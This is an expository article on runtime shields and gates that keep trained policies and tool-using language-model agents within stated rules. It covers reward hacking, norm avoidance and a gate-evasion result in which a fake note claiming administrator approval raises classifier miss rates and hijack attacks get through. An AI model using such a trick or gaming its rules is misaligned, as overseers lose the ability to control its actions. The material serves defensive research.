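# Runtime Shielding of Trained Policies: Violations Before and After Enforcement

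## What a shield is and what counts as a violation

Runtime shielding is a technique for keeping a system with learned behaviour within stated rules while it runs. A separate layer, the shield, checks each action the system proposes and blocks, replaces or adjusts any that would break a rule. The technique comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. Researchers now apply it to game-playing programs, to simulated vehicles and robots and, in a looser form, to language models that operate software tools.

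Adding a shield to a trained system raises three questions: how the shield changes the number and kind of rule violations, how to measure violations with and without it, and whether the violations a system commits without the shield predict those that remain with it. The answers depend a good deal on what counts as a rule and what counts as breaking one.

### Policies, and why reward leaves violations

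A policy is the learned rule by which an agent picks an action in each situation. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns its policy by trial and error. It acts, the environment returns a new situation and a number called the reward, and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that led to more reward. The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a delivery drone on a city grid. In one cell, the action "north" moves the drone one cell north with probability $p$, and the wind carries it into a building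 with probability $1-p$.

A policy trained with a penalty for breaking a rule may still break it, because training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$. Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A steady gain can outweigh a small chance of a large penalty. Suppose the penalty for a violation is 1,000 points and a shortcut leads to a violation in one of every 2,000 runs. The penalty then averages half a point per run, so a policy that gains one point by taking the shortcut does better on average than one that obeys the rule.

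*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a controller that has to keep a ball bouncing by hitting it. The penalty is 1 for each hit and 1,000 for losing the ball. Training produced a near-optimal strategy that needed about 48 hits in 120 seconds but was still unsafe.

Trained policies can also fail for reasons other than badly set penalties. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) points out that a hand-written reward can overlook a detail which the agent then exploits, and that even a policy trained on a correct reward may fail in states unlike those in its training. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) adds that penalties give no guarantee about what the system has learnt, such as which rule it favours when two conflict. It also describes "norm avoidance",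 a relative of reward hacking in which the agent games the rules.

Penalties sometimes work. In one drone demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the agent without a shield eventually learned to avoid collisions. In the other demonstration, it settled on the shortest and narrowest route between the buildings, which carried a relatively high risk of hitting one.

### Kinds of norm

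A norm is a stated rule on conduct, whether its origin is legal, social or ethical. A safety constraint on a robot is one kind of norm. Deontic logic, the logic of duty, sorts norms into a few types:

- A prohibition rules something out: do not drive through a red light.
- An obligation requires something: return your friend's car by noon.
- A permission allows something: you may turn right at a red light if it is safe.
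- A contrary-to-duty obligation says what to do once another norm is broken: if you return the library book late, you must pay a fine.

Obligation, prohibition and permission can be defined in terms of one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out the traditional scheme, in which forbidding $p$ is the same as obliging not-$p$, and $p$ is permissible when there is no obligation of not-$p$. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, uses a stronger sort of permission, an explicit exception that overrides a prohibition, such as being allowed to turn right at a red light. A machine that applies this exception also needs a definitional rule, "turning right counts as proceeding", to link the exception to the ban on proceeding at red. If a shield's designer encodes the ban but forgets the exception, the shield will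 stop lawful turns. Blocking an action that would have broken no norm is called over-blocking.

Prohibitions and obligations also differ in when a violation is counted. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) represents a prohibition as a ban that holds at all times, and an obligation as a triggering condition, a condition that discharges it and a time limit. An agent therefore violates a prohibition at the moment it performs the banned act. It usually violates an obligation by omission, which counts as a violation only when the time runs out. A shield that can only block actions cannot remedy omissions, because that requires making the agent act.

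Contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply once another duty has been violated, matter because no shield is certain to stop every violation. Some ways of continuing after a first violation are better than others, and the new duty can itself be violated. A reader who returns a library book late and never pays the fine has broken two norms. These duties are also awkward to formalise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives the example of a promise. You ought to keep it; if you keep it, you ought not to apologise; if you do not keep it, you ought to apologise; and in fact you do not keep it. People find these four statements consistent, but in standard deontic logic they imply both a duty to apologise and a duty not to.

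Most shields use rules written in linear temporal logic, a notation for stating that a condition holds always, at the next step or eventually. Neufeld considers it ideal for straightforward safety constraints but less suited to legal or ethical norms.

### "Never" and "eventually"

Independently of the first distinction, a rule can be a safety rule or a liveness rule. A safety rule requires that something bad never happens, such as leaving the house with the stove on. A liveness rule requires that something good eventually happens, such as paying your sister back. A finite record can prove that someone broke the stove rule but not the debt rule, because the debtor may still pay later. Adding a deadline turns the liveness rule into a safety rule, so an experimenter can count violations of it.

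Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered mechanisms that watch a program step by step and halt it when it is about to break a rule, and proved that they can enforce only safety rules. One of his examples forbids a program to send any message after it has read a file. A monitor can enforce this rule with two memory states, "no file read yet" and "file read", by rejecting every send in the second state.

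Such monitors cannot enforce some rules. For example, whether a program leaks a secret depends partly on what it would have done in other runs, which a monitor never observes. The monitor can at best enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending, which stops harmless messages along with the leaks.

Shields can partly enforce liveness. For example, a shield can keep a drone from draining its battery before it reaches its destination, so that arrival remains possible. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains that making the drone arrive is harder, because the shield may intervene too early, when the agent would have arrived by itself.

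### The control loop and the ways to intervene

Without a shield, the agent observes the current state, the policy picks an action, and the environment carries it out and moves to a new state. A shield acts between observation and execution, and can intervene in several ways. Designers of a classical shield use a formal statement of the norms and a simplified model of the environment to compute in advance which actions are acceptable in which states.

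In masking, the shield determines which actions are acceptable before the policy chooses among them. In a worked example from *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026), the mask removes any action with more than a 5 percent risk of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps, assuming all later choices are as safe as possible. In states where no action passes this test, the shield allows the least risky actions, so a violation can occur even when the shield works as designed.

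In replacement, the shield checks the action the policy has chosen and, if it is unacceptable, executes another. The substitute may be a fixed action such as braking, the safest action available, or the acceptable action that the policy rates highest. The last option changes the learned behaviour least.

Projection suits continuous commands such as a steering angle or a motor torque. The shield looks for the acceptable command closest to the proposed one, which Krasowski and colleagues write as

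$$\tilde a = \arg\min_{\hat a}\ \mathrm{dist}(a,\hat a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \varphi(s,\hat a)=1,$$

where $a$ is the proposed command, $s$ the state, and $\varphi$ equals 1 for commands that the shield has verified as safe. If a policy asks for an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared and the verified range ends at 2, the vehicle accelerates at 2. A shield of this type is often called a safety filter. Projection needs a sensible measure of distance, and separate actions may not have one: "brake" is no nearer to "turn left" than "sound the horn" is.

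Refusal is the typical intervention for a language-model agent, which is a language model connected to tools. The agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to send an email, change a booking or run a command. A gate checks each call before it runs and refuses those that break a rule. The model reads the refusal and proposes another action, which may be just as bad. There is usually time for this exchange when changing a booking, but not when controlling a moving car.

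The literature uses "pre-shield" and "post-shield" in two incompatible senses. Pranger and Könighofer use the terms for where the shield acts in the loop, so a pre-shield masks actions before the policy chooses one, and a post-shield corrects the choice afterwards. Brorholt and colleagues use them for when the shield is applied, so a pre-shield is on while the policy learns, and a post-shield is used only after learning ends. A mask fitted to a finished policy is therefore a pre-shield in the first sense and a post-shield in the second. The phrases "shielded in training" and "shielded after training" avoid the confusion.

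A policy shielded during training adapts to the shield's corrections. Brorholt and colleagues warn that these corrections can reduce the performance of a policy shielded only after training, which has not adapted to them.

### Minimal interference, and what to count

A shield could satisfy many safety rules by never letting the agent do anything. To prevent this, *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer et al., 2015) also requires minimum interference, which means the shield should change the system's output only when necessary, and then as little as possible. The paper's example is a set of traffic lights where a highway meets a farm road. The two roads must never have green together, and both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches. Permanent red on both roads would obey both rules but stop all traffic. The paper's shield changes only the forbidden combinations of lights.

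Whether a shield needs to intervene depends on its model of the world. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 100-litre water tank that must not overflow. Once the inflow valve opens, it must stay open for three seconds, and it may let in up to 2 litres a second while nothing flows out. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Opening it at 94 would overfill the tank only in the worst case, not with a weaker inflow or some outflow. The shield interferes minimally by the standard of its model, but in many actual runs it blocks an action that would have done no harm.

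A violation is an executed action, or an omission, that breaks a norm. A proposed action that the shield blocks is not a violation, though it may reveal something about the policy, so counting interventions is a poor substitute for counting violations. A violation that still occurs with the shield on is a residual violation. Its meaning depends on whether the norm was covered, which requires that the shield's rules encode the norm and its inputs allow a check. The traffic-light shield, for example, does not protect against a green phase too short for pedestrians, because it has no rule about pedestrians. A block can also lead to a new violation of another kind or at a later time, which is called displacement. For example, a delivery robot that is blocked from cutting across a lawn may miss its deadline as a result.

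### From program monitors to gates for language models

The idea of one controller disabling some of another's actions goes back at least to the supervisory control theory of the 1980s. In computer security, Schneider's monitors could halt a program, and later designs could also suppress, insert or delay its actions. Bloem and colleagues designed their shield for hardware, which must produce an output at every clock tick. The shield therefore cannot halt or wait for more information, and has to correct a wrong output at once.

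Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the shield to reinforcement learning in a paper released in 2017 and presented at a conference in 2018. Fulton and Platzer independently developed a related method at about the same time, using a theorem prover. An important change was that shields began to plan ahead. In *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) note that earlier enforcers stepped in only when the record of events was about to break the rule, which can be too late for a machine with momentum, such as a car that has to slow down long before it reaches a cliff.

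Alshiekh and colleagues also noted that a shield that corrects actions after the policy chooses them works on a policy that has stopped learning, even if that policy was not designed for a shield. They advised leaving the shield on even when the policy was trained with it, because the final policy may still choose unsafe actions.

In a November 2025 review article in *Communications of the ACM*, Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield's guarantees hold only relative to its world model, so the shield will miss any hazard the model misses. Pranger and Könighofer wrote in 2026 that shielding had seen little use in reinforcement learning research because convenient tools were lacking and writing the model takes expertise.

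The modelling problem is harder for gates on language-model agents, because the rules usually start out as ordinary prose and the environment is whatever the agent's tools can reach. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and found runtime monitoring to be the most mature way of enforcing rules on such agents, though its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. They see writing the rules as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models that translated plain-language descriptions into a formal planning language got the meaning right in only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of cases. If a rule is mistranslated, a gate can enforce it correctly and still allow conduct that its owner meant to forbid.

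## What the mathematics of shielding guarantees

If a norm is formalized correctly and the designer's model of the environment is sound, a proof can show that the shielded system never breaks the norm, whichever policy it runs. A small grid can illustrate how the proof works and what it depends on.

### A shield computed by hand

A cleaning robot moves around six cells:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
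|---|---|---|---|
| Top | A (dock) | B (mud) | C (ramp) |
| Bottom | D (washing mat) | E (bare floor) | F (carpet) |

At each step the robot moves one cell up, down, left or right, except on the ramp, where it slides down to the carpet whatever action it picks and cannot climb back. The robot starts at the dock with clean wheels. The norm forbids it to be on the carpet with muddy wheels.

The designer first builds a model that lists the cells each action can lead to from each cell. The model leaves out rewards because they do not affect whether the norm holds. The designer then expresses the norm as an automaton, whose state records only as much of the robot's path as is needed to check the norm. Here the states are clean, muddy and violated. Entering B switches the automaton to muddy, and entering D switches it back to clean. If the robot enters F while the automaton is in the muddy state,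 the automaton moves to violated and stays there.

The product pairs each cell with the automaton states that can occur there. Starting from the dock, the robot can reach nine pairs: A clean, A muddy, B muddy, C muddy, D clean, E clean, E muddy, F clean and F violated. The norm concerned the robot's history, but in the product it only requires that the robot never enter F violated.

The designer then looks for the states from which the robot can always avoid a violation. The search starts with the set $W_0$ of all states except F violated, and keeps removing states that offer no way to stay inside the set:

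$$W_{i+1}=\{x\in W_i:\ \mathrm{Post}(x,a)\subseteq W_i\ \text{for some action } a\}.$$

$\mathrm{Post}(x,a)$ is the set of states that action $a$ can lead to from $x$. The first pass removes the state C muddy, since the robot will slide from there onto the carpet. The next pass removes nothing, because a robot on the mud can still go left or down. The remaining seven states form the winning region $W$, and the shield allows exactly the actions whose outcomes all lie in $W$. On this grid, it stops the robot from moving right from B, and from moving right from E when its wheels are muddy. With clean wheels, the robot may still go from E onto the carpet.

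The term "winning region" comes from game theory. Alshiekh and colleagues treat the computation as a game in which the environment tries to force a violation. The shield allows an action only if the system can still win whatever the environment does next. If the mud is so slippery that every move out of B might end on the ramp, the second pass also removes B muddy, and the shield keeps the robot out of the mud altogether.

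The safety proof is by induction. The robot starts in $W$, every state in $W$ has at least one allowed action, and every allowed action leads back into $W$, which contains no violation. This argument does not depend on the policy. The shield also does not interfere needlessly, because every action it blocks could lead to a state from which the environment can force a violation. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) restates the result for probabilistic environments. If the permitted probability of a violation is zero, a shield of this kind makes every policy safe and leaves every safe policy unchanged.

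The model can be much coarser than the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues allow a model with finitely many states even when the environment has infinitely many, as long as the model includes everything the environment can do. If the model also includes behavior that the environment can't produce, the only effect is that the shield may block some actions unnecessarily.

### Limits on the risk of each action

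Where almost any action has some tiny chance of ending badly, a shield that tolerates no risk may block nearly everything. A probabilistic shield instead computes how risky each action is. Let $r_k(x)$ be the lowest achievable probability of a violation within $k$ steps from state $x$. It is 1 if the violation has already happened, and $r_0(x)=0$ otherwise. For the other states,

$$r_k(x,a)=\sum_{x'}P(x'\mid x,a)\,r_{k-1}(x'),\qquad r_k(x)=\min_a r_k(x,a).$$

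The value $r_k(x,a)$ is the $k$-step risk of action $a$, on the assumption that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards.

Suppose that on the slippery mud a move left ends on the ramp with probability 0.02, and a move down with probability 0.10. The two-step risks are then 0.02 for left, 0.10 for down and 1 for right. With a fixed limit of 5 percent, the shield allows only the move left. With $k=1$ all three risks would be zero, because the robot reaches the carpet only in the second step. A shield with too short a horizon does not account for violations that occur beyond it.

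Many shields compare each action with the safest one available. The common multiplicative rule allows an action if $\delta\cdot r(x,a)\le r(x)$, for some $\delta$ between 0 and 1. With $\delta=0.5$ the robot may accept up to twice the minimum risk, which is 4 percent, so it can only go left. With $\delta=0.1$ it may also go down. If the safest action carries no risk, the rule blocks every risky action, however small the risk and whatever the value of $\delta$. Heck and colleagues observed this in all their test environments and therefore also tested an additive version, which allows a fixed amount of extra risk.

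Computing these risks for every state in advance becomes impractical as the environment grows. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) computes them while the agent is between decisions. For example, a service robot driving down a corridor has no choice to make until it reaches the end, and the shield can use that time to build a small model of the near future and check the possible turns.

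### Why a limit per step is not a limit per episode

If each of 100 steps carries an independent 1 percent risk of a violation, the probability of at least one violation is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63 percent. A shield can still approve every step correctly, because each risk estimate assumes that the agent will be careful afterwards. The agent then takes another risk at the next step.

An example from Heck and colleagues shows why a shield needs memory to prevent this. The agent passes through three states. In each of the first two, it can take or decline a gamble with a 10 percent chance of disaster, and in the third it faces a 10 percent chance that it can't avoid. Taking one optional gamble gives a total risk of 19 percent, and taking both gives 27.1 percent. If the limit for the episode is 20 percent, the shield should allow the second gamble only if the agent declined the first.

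Even with memory, Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can both keep every policy within the limit and avoid interfering with safe policies. Their counterexample amounts to a coin toss that sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a fatal door. The limit is 50 percent, so a policy that takes the fatal door in only one of the rooms is safe, while a policy that takes it in both dies for certain. When the agent reaches for the fatal door in the left room, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the right room. Blocking the action may therefore interfere with a safe policy. But if the shield allows it, it must block the fatal door in the right room to enforce the limit, and that interferes with the safe policy that takes the fatal door only there.

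Designers therefore have to give something up. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have been careful on the paths it did not take. It never interferes with a safe policy, but it can let the overall risk exceed the limit. The pessimistic shield assumes the worst about those paths, and in their experiments it allowed no more than a shield that tolerates no risk. Heck and colleagues also define saturated shields, which guarantee that risk stays within the limit and could not allow any additional policy without exceeding it. In the example, one saturated shield permits the fatal door only on the left and another only on the right.

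Heck and colleagues approximate a saturated shield by first allowing only the safest actions, then adding risky choices from a log of the agent's behaviour as long as the worst policy the shield allows stays within the limit. An online version updates the shield between episodes. Updating it after every step would break the guarantee, because the shield could then allow the fatal door in whichever room the agent entered.

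*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) divides the permitted risk over time. It uses a backup policy trained only to avoid violations. At step $t$ the shield accepts the main policy's action only if taking it and then following the backup policy carries a risk below $\epsilon_t$. The limits $\epsilon_t$ add up to at most $\epsilon$, the permitted risk for the episode. With equal shares, a 5 percent limit over 100 steps leaves 0.05 percent for each step, which is usually stricter than necessary. The experiments instead keep a running total of the risk already taken.

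They prove that the total stays within $\epsilon$ for any main policy, provided that the backup policy's own risk at the start is below $\epsilon$. That condition looks slightly too weak. If the first move is forced and carries a risk just under $\epsilon$, the actions approved later can add nearly as much again, so the starting risk should count toward the same limit. In tests on four small tasks, the measured compliance rate reached the target in three. In the fourth, media streaming, it was 95.1 percent against a target of 96 percent, a shortfall within the measurement error.

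### Budgets, and models learned from data

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids the coin-toss problem in another way. The agent starts with a violation budget equal to the permitted probability $p$. With each action, it also declares its budget for each possible next state. The shield accepts the choice only if the average of these next budgets is no larger than the current budget. Before the coin toss, an agent with a budget of 0.5 can assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, or the reverse. The shield no longer has to infer what the agent would have done in the other room, because the agent has already committed to a budget for each room.

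A policy trained without a shield makes no such declarations. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues trained their agents with the shield on and used a heuristic to help choose the budgets. Adding this shield after training would require a separate component to divide the budget, and a poor division would make the shield block actions unnecessarily.

Most probabilistic shields require exact transition probabilities, but in practice designers have to estimate them from samples. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues focus on this problem. They replace each estimate with a confidence interval and design the shield for the worst probabilities the intervals allow. For example, if an action has never led to the ramp in 100 trials, the 95 percent interval they use still allows a probability of up to 3.6 percent. If all the intervals contain the true values, every policy the shield admits meets the limit in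 the real environment. The guarantee therefore holds with the intervals' overall confidence, which was 95 percent in the experiments.

The researchers tested this on media streaming, a grid with coloured bombs and Pac-Man, using 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action. Shields built on plain estimates often missed the required safety level when samples were few or moderate, although their agents earned high rewards. The robust shields met it, but their agents earned lower rewards when data were scarce, and sometimes the intervals were so wide that no shield could meet the limit. Each safety figure comes from 15 evaluation episodes, averaged over three training runs, which is too few to check a limit of a few percent closely, so the case for the robust shield rests mainly on the proof.

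### Safety filters for continuous commands

A car's speed and distance from a wall vary continuously, so nobody can list its states as on the grid. Control engineers replace the winning region with a function $h(x)$ that is zero or positive where the system is safe, and negative elsewhere. If the state changes according to $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$, where $u$ is the command, then $h$ is a control barrier function when every safe state has an available command that satisfies

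$$\nabla h(x)^{\top}\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)\ \ge\ -\alpha\,h(x),\qquad \alpha>0.$$

The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes. The condition lets $h$ fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero, so a system that starts safe never crosses the boundary. The filter then picks the acceptable command nearest to the policy's proposal $u_{\text{policy}}$:

$$\min_{u}\ \lVert u-u_{\text{policy}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to the condition above and the limits on } u.$$

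When the distance is squared and the constraint is linear in $u$, this is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve at every control step.

For example, suppose a car is 12 metres from a wall, travelling at 10 metres per second, with brakes that can slow it by up to $b=5$ metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is $v^2/2b=10$ metres. A suitable barrier function is the remaining distance minus the stopping distance, $h=d-v^2/2b$, which here equals 2. With $\alpha=1$ per second, the condition on the acceleration $u$ is $-10-2u\ge-2$, so the car must brake by at least 4. If the policy proposes braking by 1, the filter changes the command to 4. If it proposes 4.5, the filter leaves the command unchanged. A larger $\alpha$ would let the car get closer to the wall before the filter changes the command.

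The car can always satisfy the condition by braking fully. The simpler choice $h=d$ would not work, because the distance alone does not show whether a fast car can still stop. In practice, much of the difficulty is finding a function that accounts for such limits. The guarantee also depends on the numbers in the model being accurate. If the road is wet and the brakes can slow the car at only 4 m/s², it needs 12.5 metres to stop and hits the wall, even though $h$ was positive. A digital controller also holds each command for a short time, so the designer needs some margin for what happens between updates.

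### Obligations that blocking cannot enforce

A shield that can only refuse actions cannot make an agent deliver a parcel, because the agent may keep proposing harmless actions forever. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves a related result for gates on tool-using agents. One example is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. The gate must decide on a proposed payment at once. If it refuses, it may block an agent that was about to confirm, and if it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come and the gate cannot take the money back. Replacing the payment with another action does not help either. A mechanism that can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives can enforce the rule, but a gate cannot do this with an irreversible action.

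Ray's general theorem extends Schneider's result on program monitors. It states that a gate can enforce a safety rule if and only if it can recognise violations of that rule from the history so far. A gate with suitable memory can therefore enforce a daily cap on transfers or a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access.

To enforce liveness, a shield has to push the agent towards certain actions. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the STARs*, do this with policies that choose at random among actions with given probabilities. STARs stands for Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields. A strategy template describes a whole family of successful strategies through local conditions on actions:

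- The agent must never take an unsafe action.
- It may take a co-live action only finitely many times, so it must eventually stop.
- If it keeps returning to the states where a live group of actions is available, it must keep taking actions from that group.

An algorithm computes the template from the graph of possible moves, without knowing their probabilities. At run time, the shield adjusts the policy's probability $\mu(a)$ for each action as follows:

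$$\mu''(a)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } a \text{ is unsafe}\\ \mu(a)-\gamma\, n_a & \text{if } a \text{ is co-live}\\ \mu(a)+\gamma\, n_H & \text{if } a \text{ belongs to the live group } H.\end{cases}$$

$n_a$ is the number of times the agent has taken the co-live action, and $n_H$ is the number of times it has visited the group's states since it last took one of the group's actions. Other actions keep their value. The shield sets negative values to zero, rescales the rest to sum to 1, removes any action whose share is at or below a threshold $\theta$, and rescales again.

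Suppose a robot at a junction turns towards its charger with probability 0.02 and otherwise drives on. After five missed turnings, $\gamma=0.1$ raises the probability of turning to 35 percent, and $\gamma=1$ to 84 percent. After 97 missed turnings with $\theta=0.01$ and $\gamma=1$, the shield removes the option of driving on, so the robot is certain to turn. The 2025 version of *Follow the STARs* suggests raising $\gamma$ when the battery is low and keeping it small otherwise, so that the robot mostly follows its trained policy.

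Anand and colleagues prove that every run starting in the winning region meets the requirement, with certainty or with probability 1, depending on how the designer computed the template. If the requirement is that something eventually happens, the guarantee sets no deadline for it. They also show that for runs of any fixed length, small enough values of $\gamma$ and $\theta$ keep the shielded behaviour close to the original, provided the original behaviour was compatible with the requirement.

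The researchers tested the shield on 383 random grids, where a robot trained to collect rewards also had to keep visiting a target area. Raising $\gamma$ increased the visits and lowered the reward, more steeply when the target was far from the rewards. Simply making the policy more random could not raise visits above a very low level. In a cooking game with up to 2.2 million states, computing the shield took about an hour.

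The last test used a simulated lunar lander. The trained policy landed safely but did not account for a randomly placed helipad, which it reached in 10.5 percent of 200 runs. A safety shield meant to keep the craft within bounds and stop it landing elsewhere raised this to 31 percent, and STARs raised it to 87 percent. The proof does not cover this result, because the lander's state has eight dimensions and the shield used a crude grid of only its horizontal and vertical position, so the theorem's premise about the model did not hold. The failures in the remaining 13 percent of runs therefore do not contradict the theorem.

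### When the checker can be wrong

The guarantees so far assume that the shield can determine whether an action breaks the norm. A gate can check a cap on transfers exactly by adding up the amounts. It cannot check a ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients exactly, because that requires judging whether a text contains personal data. Gates often use a classifier for this, such as a language model that scores each proposed call. The miss rate $\beta$ is the share of violating calls that the classifier lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of harmless calls that it stops.

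Ray shows that for a single decision, the information available to the gate determines the lowest possible false-block rate at each miss rate. Combining or wrapping classifiers cannot improve on this limit without adding new information. If all $H$ calls in an episode are violations and the errors are independent, a miss rate of $\beta$ per call gives a probability of $1-(1-\beta)^H$ that at least one violation gets through. With $\beta=0.01$ and $H=100$, this is the same 63 percent as before. If only a share $q$ of the proposed calls are violations, the probability is $1-(1-q\beta)^H$, or about 10 percent for $q=0.1$.

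A gate with an imperfect classifier can still have a guarantee. Its designer collects examples of violating calls and sets the blocking threshold so that the expected miss rate is at most $\delta/H$. The probability of an unsafe episode is then at most $\delta$, even if errors are not independent, provided that the violating calls in use statistically resemble the examples. A designer who has recordings of whole episodes can calibrate on those instead and avoid dividing by $H$.

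The guarantee can also be empty, because blocking everything satisfies it. Ray tested 23 classifiers on instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers try to hijack tool-using agents. When the target was a 5 percent miss rate on a single decision, the procedure set every classifier to block everything. The small sample is enough to explain this. The calibration method adds one imaginary miss, so with $n$ examples it cannot certify a miss rate below $1/(n+1)$. Each calibration set held about half of the 35 violating items, which puts that limit above 5 percent. At a target of 10 percent, the classifier Gemma-2-9B missed 1 percent of the violations but blocked 78 percent of the harmless instructions. Certifying a 5 percent limit over $H = 100$ calls by dividing the target by $H$ would take at least 1,999 examples of violations.

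Attackers weaken the guarantee further. Ray added a short note to the text shown to the classifiers, which said that an administrator had already approved the request. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the eleven classifiers in this test. If an attacker can raise the miss rate by at most $\eta$ per call, the bound for the episode becomes $\delta+H\eta$. Over 100 calls, even an increase of 1 percentage point per call raises the bound to at least 1, so it no longer guarantees anything.

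Ray also proves that no method can reliably predict residual violations from runs without the gate alone. Two agents may behave identically in those runs and face the same classifier, but respond differently to a block. One stops, while the other may propose a new violation. No amount of data from runs without the gate can distinguish them.

Ray also ran a small language-model agent on 949 AgentDojo episodes per condition. Attacks succeeded in 45 episodes without a gate and in 4 with a strict gate, which blocked 78 percent of all calls and lowered task success from 25.4 to 18.0 percent. A lighter gate blocked 12 percent of calls, and attacks succeeded in 30 episodes, but the drop from 45 could be due to chance. In a separate comparison of 389 matched tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict gate and 5 only with it. The corresponding numbers for the lighter gate were 29 and 22.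 Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking changes what the agent does next, although ordinary variation between runs may explain some of them.

### The premises, and what follows when one fails

The proofs differ in detail, but they share a set of premises. The robot and the car show what happens when one of these fails:

| Premise | Example of failure | Resulting violation |
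|---|---|---|
| The model is correct | The car's brakes are weaker than the filter assumes | The filter approves a command after which no braking can prevent a collision |
| The shield observes the state | A sensor misses mud on the wheels | The shield treats the robot as clean and lets it onto the carpet |
| The system starts in a safe state | Someone switches the shield on when the muddy robot is already on the ramp | The robot reaches the carpet whatever the shield does |
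| The rules encode the norm | The automaton tracks mud but not wet paint | The robot carries paint onto the carpet, and the shield never intervenes |
| A corrective action is available | A fault leaves the muddy robot at E able to move only right | The shield has no acceptable substitute for the move onto the carpet |

Each kind of failure produces a different pattern of violations. If the rules omit a norm, the shield prevents violations of that norm only by accident, and may add some by blocking other actions and pushing the policy toward ones that break it. An error in the model or a sensor matters only in the situations it affects. A run that starts in an unsafe state may have one early violation and no others, and for some robot policies the region of starting states certified as safe covers only part of the states they encounter. Even a correct shield can fail when no corrective action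 is available, as when ghosts trap a Pac-Man player and every legal move breaks a norm.

If all the premises hold and the shield tolerates no risk, the residual violation rate on the covered norm is zero for every policy. The violation rate before enforcement then doesn't affect the residual rate, though it may still help predict how often the shield intervenes. No other kind of guarantee in this section fixes the residual rate itself. A probabilistic guarantee sets the same upper limit for all policies, and their rates can differ below it.

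Heck and colleagues' experiments contain an example. They compared an agent trained only for reward, a timid agent trained to prefer safe choices, and one that acted at random. The table gives the probability of a violation per episode, without a shield and with the online shield at a limit of 5 percent:

| Environment | Agent | Without a shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone delivery | Reward only | 24.0% | 4.9% |
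| Drone delivery | Timid | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Drone delivery | Random | 96.2% | 0.0% |
| Power management | Reward only | 47.9% | 4.7% |
| Power management | Timid | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Power management | Random | 13.1% | 0.5% |

All six results are within the limit. In power management, the agents rank in the same order with and without the shield, but in drone delivery the random agent goes from worst without the shield to best with it. This is probably because the shield approves a risky choice only after the agent has proposed it at the same point in an earlier episode, and a random agent rarely repeats a choice. Each agent therefore ended up with a somewhat different shield, so these figures cannot show how the policies compare under the same one.

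With an imperfect classifier, the residual rate depends directly on the policy. If the miss rate $\beta$ is constant and blocking does not affect later proposals, the residual rate per call is $q\beta$, so doubling the rate $q$ at which the policy proposes violations doubles the residual rate. This relation can fail when the agent reacts to a block, as Ray's pair of identical-looking agents shows.

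When the model is wrong in some states, the residual violation rate depends on how often the policy visits them. A safety margin that was wide enough for one policy can therefore fail for a new one. In such cases, the violation rate before enforcement may be a poor guide to the rate after it. For example, a driving policy may avoid nearly all collisions without a filter by braking late and hard, but it then often relies on brakes whose strength the filter overestimates.

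## How violations are counted before and after enforcement

To test whether a policy's violations without a shield predict its residual violations, an experimenter needs both counts for the same policy. The experimenter can run the policy twice, once with the shield on and once with it off, run it once with a shield that records its decisions without acting on them, or apply the shield's rules to previously recorded traces. These methods can give different counts even for the same policy and shield, because blocking an action changes which states the policy visits next.

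### Running the policy with the shield on and off

*Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) compares trained controllers with and without a shield on eight simulated systems, including a quadcopter, a pole balanced on a cart and a line of four cars. Each controller ran for 1,000 episodes of 5,000 steps from random starting states. An average of 79 episodes per 1,000 broke a safety limit without the shield, and none did with it.

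Comparing violations with and without the shield is more precise when both runs use the same seed. The seed fixes the random numbers behind the starting state, the disturbances and any random choices by the policy. If nothing else varies, the two runs are identical until the shield first intervenes, so every later difference follows from that intervention. With unmatched seeds, chance accounts for part of the difference. This averages out over thousands of episodes, but in a small experiment it can hide the shield's effect or look like one.

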